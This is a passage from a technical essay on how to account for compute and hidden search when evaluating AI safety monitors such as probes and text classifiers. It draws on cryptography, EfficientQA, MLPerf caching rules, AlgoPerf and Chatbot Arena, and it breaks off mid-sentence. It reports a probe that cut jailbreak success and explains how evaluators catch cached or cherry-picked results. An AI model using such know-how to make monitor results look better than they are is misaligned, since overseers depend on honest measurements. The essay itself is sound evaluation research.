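The two recommended changes would require cryptographers to recheck many proofs. Constructivity also requires deciding how small B must be. Bernstein and Lange acknowledge that people working together have already written programs of several gigabytes, so a tight limit could exclude attacks that real attackers might find. They answer that a small program could in principle simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and looks for attacks. This argument concerns only what is possible, so it gives little help in choosing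 a value for B.

Constructivity is easier to apply to safety methods. An evaluator could ask each team for a script that rebuilds its monitor from a public base model, with a limit on the script's size and on the FLOPs it uses. For the probe in the earlier example, the script would be short and would use 6.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. A tight enough size limit would prevent a team from avoiding the charge by putting the trained parameters in the script. However, it wouldn't prevent a team from leaving out the compute used to try forty prompts, because the script would need only the chosen prompt, which would fit within almost any size limit.

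### The case for allowing preparation

Many cryptographers still prefer to assume that attackers have free advice. They call such attackers non-uniform because the advice can differ for each system. One reason for this assumption is that real attackers prepare. A standard is public and stays the same for years, so a determined attacker can build tables for it and use them against many victims. *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete* (Dodis, Guo and Katz) gives the example of rainbow tables, a later relative of Hellman's tables.

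Cryptographers also have a technical reason to consider attackers with advice. They build large protocols from smaller parts, and an attacker may carry information from one part into the next, where it acts like advice. Some proofs that the combined protocol is secure therefore work only if each part is secure against attackers with advice. A definition that excluded such attackers would be more realistic for a single part but might not support conclusions about the whole protocol.

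Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, argue that a popular simplified model of hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, overestimates security against non-uniform attackers. A common remedy is to limit the size of the advice without counting the work needed to produce it. *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which the attacker computes S bits of advice beforehand and can then make T queries during the attack. Proofs in this model show how security depends on storage and running time together, and they hold however much preparation the attacker did.

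By contrast, Galbraith argues in the lecture *Security levels in cryptography* that the attacks on fixed elliptic-curve groups are irrelevant in practice, because all of them need more than 2^128 operations of preparation. For scale, he estimates that all the bitcoin-mining machines running at the time computed about 2^66.7 hashes per second in total. At that rate, 2^60 steps would take about a hundredth of a second, and 2^170 steps would take about 2^78 years. Mining machines can't easily do other work, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

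So the size of the preparation matters more than whether it is allowed. Someone may already have built a table that takes 2^60 steps, but there is no point planning for one that takes 2^170. Assuming free advice makes sense for a defender who wants a guarantee and can't observe what attackers have done. It is much less suitable for comparing the efficiency of two methods whose developers know how much compute they used and could report it.

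### EfficientQA charged for stored knowledge

Machine-learning researchers tested a charge for storage in EfficientQA, a competition held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Teams had to build systems that answer factual questions without looking anything up online. Choi and Kwiatkowski (2020) explained in *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering* that teams could store knowledge in documents, databases or a neural network's parameters. The organisers counted the bytes used by any of these, as well as by the code.

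*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the competition, which received 39 submissions from 18 teams. It had four tracks. One had no size limit, two limited systems to 6 gibibytes (GiB) and 500 mebibytes (MiB), or about 6.4 billion and 524 million bytes, and the last went to the smallest system that answered at least 25% of questions correctly. The organisers kept the test questions hidden and scored answers automatically against a reference list. Human raters then checked the answers of the leading systems.

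| Track | Leading system by automatic score | Automatic score | Definitely correct, by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Microsoft's UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| 6 GiB | Facebook's system | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| Smallest above 25% | Smaller version of the same system | 26.8% | 32.5% |

With the 6 GiB limit, the leading system scored less than one percentage point lower than in the unlimited track. Reducing the limit from 6 GiB to 500 MiB lowered the score by about 20 points. The ranking in the 500 MiB track depended on the scoring method. A system from the Korean company Naver came second by the automatic score, with 32.1%, but first according to the human raters, with 42.2%.

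The London and Facebook system is the clearest example of work that a byte limit doesn't count. Its developers used name-recognition software to extract likely answers from Wikipedia passages, and a language model to write a question for each answer. They then ran a separate question-answering system on each question and kept only the pairs where its answer matched the extracted one. The final database combined 2.3 million generated pairs with existing question sets. To answer a new question, the system found the most similar stored question and returned its answer.

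The competition counted the storage for the pairs but not the computation used to generate and check them, although the checking alone took at least 2.3 million runs of the larger system. In effect, the developers used a lot of computation to find short, useful advice. The smallest version kept only 40,000 generated pairs and was about 29 megabytes. The organisers' smallest example system that passed 25% was a neural network nearly 200 times larger, at 5.65 gigabytes.

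This was still more than a table of known answers, because the test questions were hidden and the developers had to predict what people would ask. The system often failed on questions they hadn't predicted. In an earlier version of the competition report, Min and colleagues write that the larger London and Facebook system got 50 of 100 sampled development questions wrong. In 47 of those cases, it had retrieved the wrong stored question.

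The organisers measured the size on disk of the complete software package, which avoided arguments about what was data and what was code. But a package can take up less space on disk than when it runs. Two of the leading 6 GiB teams compressed their Wikipedia text with specialised programs, and Facebook's system built one of its search indexes only after it started. Both techniques save bytes on disk by adding computation later. According to Min and colleagues, the competition also had a time limit, which restricts this exchange.

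At the smallest sizes, ordinary software made up much of the charge. Min and colleagues report that the standard machine-learning packages were too big, so the teams with the smallest systems had to do a lot of extra engineering. Their results therefore partly measure skill in packaging. Even so, the limits encouraged useful work on compression. *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) describes a combination of techniques that made a reference system 160 times smaller, with a 4% drop in accuracy on the competition's test questions.

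A byte limit would suit monitors that have to run on a phone or share a chip's memory with the protected model, but it would be a poor substitute for charging F. At 16 bits per parameter, a text monitor with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Judging by its FLOPs per token, the probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe has roughly 190,000 parameters, which would take up less than 400 kilobytes. The probe would be the same size whether the developers trained it once or trained a thousand versions and kept the best.

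## When may cached or shared work count as free?

A byte limit restricts what a method can store, but not how much computation it can avoid by reusing earlier work. If a monitor has already read the first 90% of an agent's transcript and can continue from there, charging it for the whole transcript again would be odd. But if it's fast only because the evaluator ran the same test items yesterday, its measured compute is useless to a customer. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the same saving would occur in deployment.

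| What the method reuses | Would deployment bring the same saving? | Reasonable charge |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt cache, which holds the server's earlier work on the start of a prompt | Often, if real prompts start alike and arrive close together | The cached price, at a realistic hit rate |
| Stored answers to repeated queries | Only as often as real queries repeat | Full cost for new queries, lookup cost for repeats |
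| Results carried between test items or runs | Rarely | Full cost of the original computation |
| Internal states the protected model computes anyway | Yes, if the monitor runs alongside that model | Only the added computation |

### Prompt caches and their prices

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. A server can store these values and reuse them for another prompt that starts with exactly the same tokens. Modular's *Prefix caching*, a page in the software company's handbook, contrasts this kind of prompt caching with storing complete questions and answers in a database. With prompt caching, the model still processes the new part of the prompt and generates a new answer.

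Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, give a cost formula with four prices:

cost = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O

I is the total number of input tokens, of which the model reads R from the cache and writes W to it. O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the price of one token of a given kind.

Suppose a monitor's prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 90,000 are already in the cache, and the monitor writes 2,000 tokens. At assumed prices per million tokens of $3 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output,

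with the cache: 10,000 × $3/10^6 + 90,000 × $0.30/10^6 + 2,000 × $15/10^6 = $0.087

without it: 100,000 × $3/10^6 + 2,000 × $15/10^6 = $0.33

The first request doesn't get this discount because it has to fill the cache. If writing to the cache costs $3.75 per million tokens, also an assumed price, the first request costs about $0.40. The discount on the second request recovers the extra cost of filling the cache. If the server deletes the stored values before a second request arrives, caching has made the monitor 20% more expensive to run.

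Caching helps most with monitors that reread a growing conversation. In the earlier example of a hundred messages with 100 tokens each, such a monitor read 505,000 tokens in total, only 10,000 of them for the first time. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, its reading bill falls to that of 59,500 fresh tokens, ignoring the surcharge for writing to the cache. That is still about six times the bill of a monitor that reads each message once. Caching reduces computation by more than it reduces the bill, because each token passes through the model's parameters only once. The model still has to relate new tokens to the stored ones, which takes extra computation in long conversations.

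The same principle applies to monitor Y from the section on units if its five calls produce five answers to one prompt. An evaluator should count the prompt once if the deployed server would process it once, and five times if the server would reprocess it for each answer.

### A published cost that was 11.7 times too high

Errors in cache accounting can be much larger than the differences evaluators want to measure. In November 2026, Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of how AI agents perform and what they cost. They applied the formula above to the token logs, using one standard price list. One run's published cost was $489.29, which was 11.7 times the recalculated cost of $41.76. Another's was $1,789.67, which was 9.9 times the recalculated cost of $180.13. The same agent had run in the same configuration about five hours earlier,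 with a similar recalculated cost but a very different published cost.

The logs of both runs are consistent with cached tokens being counted twice. In the worked example, charging the 90,000 cached tokens once at the full price and again at the cached price would give $0.357, about four times the correct cost. When the cached price is a tenth of the full price, this mistake can inflate a bill at most 11-fold, so the 11.7-fold error probably involved something else as well, such as charging both copies at the full price.

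Most published costs were accurate, with a median ratio of published to recalculated cost of 1.00 across 333 runs. Cache accounting caused some of the errors, but the published costs for 16 runs with OpenAI's o3 model were five times higher than the recalculated costs because they used an older price list.

The recalculated costs are estimates because Srinivasan and Menzies couldn't recover token records for 42 runs and had to assume some of the cache prices. When a log gave only a run's total cached tokens, they divided that total among the tasks in proportion to prompt length. An evaluator can avoid having to divide totals this way by logging fresh, cache-read, cache-write and output tokens separately for every request.

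### Stored answers and results from earlier runs

A service can also avoid running the model by storing the model's answer and returning it when the same query is repeated. Some services do this for similar queries too, which is risky in a monitor because a harmful request may differ from a harmless one by only a few words. An evaluator who allows such a cache should measure compute use and detection accuracy in the same run, with the cache switched on.

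The fraction of repeated queries in a test may depend more on how the evaluator samples them than on how often real queries repeat. If an evaluator draws 20,000 queries at random, with replacement, from a set of 5,000, about 75% of the draws will repeat an earlier query. A monitor that stores its answers would run its model on only about a quarter of the draws. If 5% of a company's real queries are repeats, the monitor would have to run its model on the other 95%, so the test would understate its compute use almost fourfold.

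Results can also carry over between whole test runs. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) describes a system for testing language-model servers that looks for a matching stored result before starting a new measurement. If it finds one for every setting, it can reproduce the full report without using a GPU. According to the paper, repeating a run then returns the old numbers, so each setting has only one independent measurement unless the user turns the cache off. Someone who ran the test three times and got identical costs could easily mistake them for evidence of precision.

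Stored results can also be out of date. Before reusing a result, the system compares several settings, including the length of the test and the format of the data. It records the configuration of the software that runs the model but doesn't compare it, so a user who changes that configuration without renaming the experiment may get a result produced under the old configuration. For safety methods, a stored result should be reused only if the prompt, model version, decision threshold and software settings all match.

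Reusing results is a good way to save the evaluator's money, for instance when only the scoring has changed. But the method's reported cost should be the cost of producing those results the first time.

### States the protected model computes anyway

Probes depend on reuse even more than prompt caches do. *When Do Model Internals Help?*, which charges a probe only for its own arithmetic, tested a "rolling" probe on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The probe scores each token, averages the scores over every stretch of 16 tokens, and uses the highest average. For L tokens and internal states with H numbers each, the study estimates

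rolling probe: 2LH + 2L FLOPs

text monitor with P parameters: 2PL FLOPs

The probe needs 4.53 million FLOPs for a conversation of average length (442 tokens). Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, needs 3.42 trillion, about 755,000 times as many. On complete responses, the probe was slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.971 compared with 0.996 for Qwen3Guard.

The probe's advantage disappears when the states don't already exist. The researchers also applied their probe to the output of smaller models by passing each conversation through Qwen2.5-32B. By the forward-pass formula, that takes

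2 × (32 × 10^9) × 442 ≈ 2.8 × 10^13 FLOPs

which is about eight times as many as Qwen3Guard uses. The probe's own arithmetic hasn't changed, but it is now a negligible part of the total.

The probe's accuracy also fell. On conversations from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, its AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.916 for Qwen3Guard and 0.955 for a fine-tuned text monitor.

The study's most striking safety result comes from this more compute-intensive arrangement. The protected model had 14 billion parameters and had lost much of its safety training after further training on harmless data. When refusals replaced every response the probe flagged, the jailbreak success rate fell from 50% to 4.2%. But the probe read states from Qwen2.5-32B, not from the protected model. The 755,000-fold saving and the drop in jailbreaks therefore come from different set-ups, and the study doesn't show both in one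 system. A probe trained on the 14-billion-parameter model's own states might achieve both, but this would need testing.

A prompt cache can also interfere with a probe. The cache usually holds the values that the model needs for attention, not the states that a probe reads. If the server uses the cache to skip the first 90,000 tokens of a prompt, it doesn't produce new states for them. A rolling probe can avoid this problem by storing its score for each token, which takes very little memory. Otherwise, the server has to process those tokens again, and the evaluator should count that work toward the probe's compute.

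### Dividing the cost of a shared forward pass

Two monitors may share a computation that each would have to run if used alone. Accountants call this a joint cost. Suppose monitors A and B are different questions put to the same 8-billion-parameter model about the same 1,000-token transcript. The model reads the transcript once, which takes 16 trillion FLOPs. It then writes 50 tokens to answer A, which takes 0.8 trillion, and 250 tokens to answer B, which takes 4 trillion. Together, the two monitors use 20.8 trillion FLOPs, ignoring the few tokens in the questions.

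There are at least three ways to charge them:

- The **stand-alone** charge is what a monitor would use without the other.
- The **incremental** charge is what it adds when the other is already running.
- The **Shapley** charge, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of what it adds over every order in which the monitors could join. With two monitors, A comes first in one order and second in the other, so its charge is (16.8 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 8.8.

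| Rule | Monitor A, trillion FLOPs | Monitor B, trillion FLOPs | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 16.8 | 20.0 | 36.8 |
| Incremental | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Shapley | 8.8 | 12.0 | 20.8 |

Only the Shapley charges add up to the computation the server did. Stand-alone charges count the reading twice, and incremental charges leave it out.

That makes the Shapley rule a good way to split a bill between two teams in a company. It is less suited to ranking methods, because A's charge depends on which other monitors are running. If a third monitor joined, A's share of the reading would fall from 8 trillion FLOPs to 5.3 trillion, even though A hadn't changed. A rival that used 12 trillion FLOPs would be charged less than A under the stand-alone rule but more under the Shapley rule.

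The choice matters even more for probes, which share a forward pass with the protected model. If the evaluator counted the probe and the protected model as equal users of that pass, the Shapley rule would charge the probe for half of it. For the 442-token conversations above, half is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOPs, or about four times what Qwen3Guard uses. The incremental rule charges the probe 4.53 million FLOPs.

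The incremental rule is right here for a company deciding what to deploy. The model will answer its users whether or not the company adds a probe, so removing the probe would save none of the forward pass. Unlike the forward pass, the reading that A and B share would stop if the company removed both monitors. A research comparison should charge each monitor the stand-alone amount, and could add the incremental amount for companies that already run the other one.

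### How MLPerf polices caching

The industry consortium MLCommons has enforced rules on reuse for years in MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that measures how fast computer systems run trained models. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports a record 24 participating organisations in the 2026 round.

The rules for the first round, in 2019, banned systems from caching queries or intermediate data. The benchmark's traffic generator, LoadGen, draws test samples at random and may draw the same one more than once. A fast system processes more samples in a given time, so it receives more repeats. Without the ban, caching would have given fast systems an extra advantage that came only from the dataset's limited size.

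The organisers check for caching by running the system first on distinct samples and then on repeated ones. If the second run is much faster, the system is probably reusing answers. They have also replaced the usual dataset with a new one to see whether speed or accuracy changes, and used different random seeds to catch systems tuned to a known sequence of queries. Under MLCommons' general submission rules, participants receive the official seeds only a week before the deadline.

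The MLCommons list of compliance tests, in a version from before the 2026 round, requires different tests for different models. Entrants using the image classifier ResNet-50 must run TEST04, the current form of the repeated-sample check. Entrants using the large language models Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x7B only have to run a different test, TEST06. MLCommons describes the tests as a basic check that can reveal anomalies and is meant to complement audits. For language models, where prompt caching can save the most, enforcing a caching ban therefore depends more on people inspecting the code.

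The rules are also stricter in the closed division than in the open one. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, entrants in the closed division must use the same model as the reference version, so that the results compare hardware and software "apples-to-apples". In the open division, they may retrain the model or use a different one. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require compliance runs only in the closed division. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results from the two divisions to clearly identify the difference.

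*MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) suggests that, to detect stored answers, the auditor ask for a small change to the model, such as removing one layer. The system should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If its answers are still good, they probably came from storage and not from the model. This check would also work well for monitors. An evaluator could damage the monitor's model and check that detection gets worse while the running time stays the same.

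Auditors also repeat the performance measurements, and by convention treat a difference of more than 2% as material. An audit takes at least four hours and sometimes several days. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes a stricter procedure for phones. The organisers build the app themselves and install it on a factory-reset phone, which has no stored answers left on it. They accept results within 5% of the submitted ones.

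Competitors do much of the remaining checking. Under MLCommons' submission rules, each participating organisation has a seat on the review committee and can vote even on matters that affect its own results. The committee may waive a violation if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking. In the first round, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and the organisers published 166 of the results. MLCommons also keeps a public log of results that it changes or withdraws after publication.

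MLPerf allows some shortcuts. In the 2026 round, one test of the DeepSeek-R1 model allowed speculative decoding, in which a small part of the model guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses. The time saved depends on the share of guesses that are right, so MLCommons (2026) prohibited entrants from manipulating that share or retraining the part that guesses, and kept the accuracy requirements unchanged. Organisers of a monitor contest could treat prompt caching similarly, by allowing it on realistic traffic and holding constant whatever determines the cache hit rate.

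### Cold starts, warm starts and query order

A cold-start test begins with empty caches, and a warm-start test begins after earlier requests have filled them. At the prices above, the monitor costs about $0.40 per request on a cold start and $0.087 once the cache is warm. If a run starts cold, the average cost per request is $0.118 over ten requests and $0.090 over a hundred. The cold-start figure is more realistic for a monitor that checks each long document once, while the warm-start figure is more realistic for one that checks the same transcript many times.

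Under MLPerf's rules, a system may load its samples into memory, compile its code and warm up its hardware caches before timing begins. These steps don't store answers, and a deployed server would do them once and then run for days.

Benchmarks for language-model servers differ in how they treat prompt caches. SemiAnalysis' *Prefix caching* explains that its InferenceX benchmark turns them off for tests with random text, so those results exclude any savings from caching. Its benchmark for AI agents leaves them on and reports the hit rate, because agents reuse much of their earlier context. Gaikwad's (2026) draft standard for testing such servers includes caching behaviour in the definition of each workload, along with input and output lengths.

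Publishing the hit rate lets readers adjust the cost to their own traffic. In the worked example, if the cache supplies a fraction h of the input tokens, the cost per request is

$0.33 − $0.27 × h

ignoring the cost of filling the cache. This gives $0.087 at a hit rate of 90% and $0.195 at 50%.

The order of the queries can change the cache hit rate even if the queries stay the same. Suppose the monitor checks ten transcripts ten times each, and each transcript supplies the 90,000 reusable tokens. If the evaluator runs all ten checks of one transcript before moving to the next, the monitor fills the cache ten times and reuses it ninety times, for a total of $11.81. If the evaluator shuffles the checks so that the server has always deleted a transcript before it comes up again, every request is charged for filling the cache and the total is $39.75, compared with $33 with caching turned off.

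Real traffic from AI agents probably lies between these extremes. Checks on one agent arrive in sequence, but the agent may spend minutes on a task between them, and other agents compete for space in the cache. The most realistic test would replay recorded requests with their original order and delays. Without such records, the evaluator can run the requests in both grouped and shuffled order and report the range.

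The order in which an evaluator tests monitors can also affect their measured costs. If two monitors use the same model and their prompts start with the same transcript, the first is charged for filling the cache and the second gets the discount. The evaluator can prevent this by clearing the cache between monitors. If they use a commercial model, that may not be possible, but they can start each monitor's prompts with a short code unique to that monitor. This prevents monitors from sharing cached text while still letting each one reuse its own.

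## How can hidden offline search be charged or exposed?

An evaluator can measure cached work from a server's logs, but usually has no record of the prompts, thresholds, seeds and settings that a team tried and dropped before the test. The team's reported compute omits this hidden search because it covers only the winning version. If the team picked that version by its test score, the score is probably too high, because the top-scoring version is likely to have benefited from luck as well as quality.

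Suppose a team tries 100 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter text monitor from earlier sections, each on 400 items of 1,000 tokens. The search takes 100 × 400 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 6.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, as much as 40,000 ordinary queries. A company that expects a billion queries can ignore this compute, since it adds only 0.004% to the monitor's total. But the error that the search introduces into the score doesn't shrink with use. Threshold search is an extreme case, because a team can test a thousand alarm thresholds on stored scores without running the model again. That search adds almost no compute to report, yet it can still inflate the result.

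### How much selection inflates a score

If a monitor judges each item correctly with probability p, its measured accuracy on n items has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02

for a true accuracy of 80% and 400 items. Most measured scores will therefore fall within a few points of 80%. Now suppose that all 100 prompts have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and that their errors are independent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 85% even though it is no better than the rest.

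| Versions tried | Average inflation, 400 items | Average inflation, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

Most of the damage comes from the first few versions. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.5 points on the smaller test.

The scores of real prompts are rarely independent, because the prompts tend to fail on the same difficult items. If the scores of each pair of prompts have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to 2.5 points. Scores at neighbouring thresholds are usually even more strongly correlated.

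Real prompts also differ in quality, so a search can find a better one. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the measurement error. The best of 100 will then score about 87% on average, but its true accuracy will be about 83.5%. The search has improved the monitor by about 3.5 points, and the score is about 3.5 points too high. The team deserves credit for the real improvement, but a reader can't separate it from luck without a second test.

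### A curve instead of one tuned score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. Suppose a team tries B randomly chosen settings and sorts the scores from v_1, the lowest, to v_B, the highest. The expected best result after k trials is

E(k) = Σ v_i × [(i/B)^k − ((i − 1)/B)^k]

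where the sum runs over i from 1 to B. The term (i/B)^k is the chance that k random draws from the recorded scores all come from the lowest i. Subtracting the next term leaves the chance that v_i is the highest score drawn. At k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It needs no extra runs, because the team already has the scores.

In an invented example, two monitors have five prompts each. Monitor R's prompts score 70, 72, 75, 78 and 85, and monitor S's prompts score 77, 78, 78, 79 and 79.

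| Prompts tried | Monitor R, expected best | Monitor S, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| 5 | 82.4 | 78.9 |
| Highest score recorded | 85 | 79 |

A paper that reported only the highest scores would show R six points ahead, but a company that has to adapt the monitor to a new kind of harm and can try only one prompt should choose S. An evaluator can multiply k by the compute used per trial to put the curve on the same scale as other compute use.

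In practice, rankings do change along such curves. Dodge and Gururangan's team ran 50 trials each of a simple statistical method (logistic regression) and a small neural network to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about 10 trials, after which the network did. In another comparison, of ways to represent words, the simplest was best with less than two hours available, a large pretrained component left unchanged was best between about six hours and a day, and training that component further was best with ten days.

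The estimate tends to be too low because its formula can draw the same trial twice, a flaw that Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) criticised in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. This is why R's expected best after five prompts is 82.4 even though one of its five prompts scored 85. Their alternative draws without repetition and is right on average. But Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, found that the alternative varies more from one set of trials to another. In simulated comparisons with 15 to 30 trials per model, it picked the worse model more often, so they recommend the original formula. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) supplies confidence bands for the curves, though these would be very wide with only five trials per monitor, as in the example.

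One limit that matters more for safety methods is that the formula assumes random search. Someone writing prompts by hand learns from each attempt, so the fortieth prompt depends on the results of the first thirty-nine. A team that works this way can still plot its best score after each attempt, but it can't treat the attempts as random draws.

The curve also doesn't remove selection inflation. For the 100 equally good prompts above, it would climb from 80% to 85%, as though searching had helped. To fix this, the team can rank the prompts by their scores on the first set of items, then replace each v_i in the formula with the same prompt's score on a second set. The curve for the 100 prompts would then stay near 80%.

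### AlgoPerf's two tuning rules

AlgoPerf, the training-algorithm benchmark described earlier, has two rules for charging hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that a person normally chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

Under the external-tuning rule, each entrant supplies a range of hyperparameters or a list of five configurations. The organisers try five configurations per workload and count only the time of the fastest. They repeat this with five sets of random seeds and take the median. The rule simulates a user who has five machines and runs the trials in parallel. It counts the waiting time but not the compute used by the other four trials.

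The self-tuning rule counts all time spent tuning towards an entrant's result. An entrant can submit either a single configuration for all workloads or an algorithm that adjusts itself during training. In AlgoPerf's first competition, the organisers gave these entries three times the external-tuning time limit, but only one beat the baseline.

Kasimbeg and colleagues report that that winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, would have come eighth under the external-tuning rule, with a score of 0.4804. The external-tuning winner was about 24% faster on the workloads that both could train. But Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, even though the baseline had five tries per workload. So its rank of eighth partly reflects the value of the extra tries, and a user with one machine might reasonably prefer Schedule-Free AdamW to several methods ranked above it.

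For the 2026 results, Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much algorithms depend on tuning for each task. They ran 100 configurations of four algorithms on all nine workloads. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 means the algorithm needed half the time allowed. For some runs that did not reach the target, they estimated the time needed.

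| Algorithm | Best configuration for each workload | Best single configuration for all | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% |

Muon was by far the fastest when tuned for each workload, while NAdamW was slightly ahead when one configuration had to be used for all workloads. With a budget of five configurations or fewer, DiLoCo had the best expected result, because only 1% of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70% to 85% for the others. Three of the four algorithms can therefore rank first, depending on how much search the comparison allows. Luck may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the first two columns, since the first column takes the best of 100 results nine separate times.

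A monitor could resemble Muon if it needs a new prompt for each company's traffic. If a benchmark let the monitor's developers tune the prompt for each test set, its results would not show buyers that extra work.

### Better settings or better ideas?

Tuning can also account for an improvement that looks like the result of a new idea or better engineering. Kasimbeg and colleagues took the two versions of Muon in the 2026 contest and changed one thing at a time:

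| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Move from JAX to PyTorch | +0.012 |
| Divide the calculation among the GPUs | +0.017 |
| Use new hyperparameters | +0.109 |

The new hyperparameters added more than six times as much as the better parallel code, but these contributions depend on the order of the changes. With the new hyperparameters already in place, the same code added 0.040 (as reported in the section on hardware), presumably because it saved enough time for well-tuned runs to finish within the limit.

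The second-place entry is an even clearer case. Its developers submitted it as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past updates to the standard AdamW algorithm. They set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads run for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it never had much effect. In practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW, and it scored 0.519. A version that did use the slow average scored 0.246 and came twelfth of 13. Anyone who read only the leaderboard names would have credited AdEMAMix with a result that came from tuning AdamW.

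Neither of AlgoPerf's rules charges for defaults that entrants found by searching before they submitted. Even in the self-tuning track, the contest did not count the sweep that gave the twelfth-placed entry its settings. That sweep tried 100 configurations, which required 900 training runs for that algorithm alone. If each run had lasted until the basic time limit for its workload, the sweep would have taken about 7,400 hours on the contest machine, compared with at most 74 hours for a single pass through all nine workloads.

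Entrants can search in this way because the nine workloads are public. Some of a default's success on them may also come from selection, as with the best of 100 prompts. An entrant with more machines can look for better defaults, so counting tuning toward the measured time reduces the advantage of a large budget but doesn't remove it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about hidden search concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of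 the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To see how much private testing could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In their simulation, testing 20 versions gave an advantage of about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions.

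LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers' simulation confuses random error with real differences between versions. LMArena doesn't consider real differences a problem, because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere.

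The organisers are right about the identical copies. If the margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is roughly 11 and two copies of the same model would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But with that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. The organisers' figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which requires several times as many votes per model.

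Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to measure score inflation or unreported search. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores that vary by about 27 points, more than random error would produce, so the researchers' figure must include real differences in quality. A company that finds a better version this way has not inflated its score, but it has used a search that its competitors may not have had, and the leaderboard doesn't disclose this. LMArena's reply addresses inflation well but barely addresses the unreported search.

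Private testing also gives companies the questions that people put to their models. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In their training experiments, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related automatic benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

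Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

### The search cost of prompts and scaffolds

Language models can now do much of the search. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used one model to improve another's scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around it). In each round, the optimizing model reads records of the agent's work and proposes a change. The system compares the old and new scaffolds on three tasks, running each task three times, and tests promising changes more broadly. On GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents, the search raised the success rate on new tasks from 56.2% to 62.9% and cut the cost per task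 from $0.78 to $0.45.

Those costs per task exclude the search, but the appendices contain enough detail to estimate it. The optimizing model cost about $9.62 for each of 25 proposed changes, and the search needed up to 5,520 task runs. The paper doesn't give the average cost of a run during the search. If it was between the old and new costs per task,

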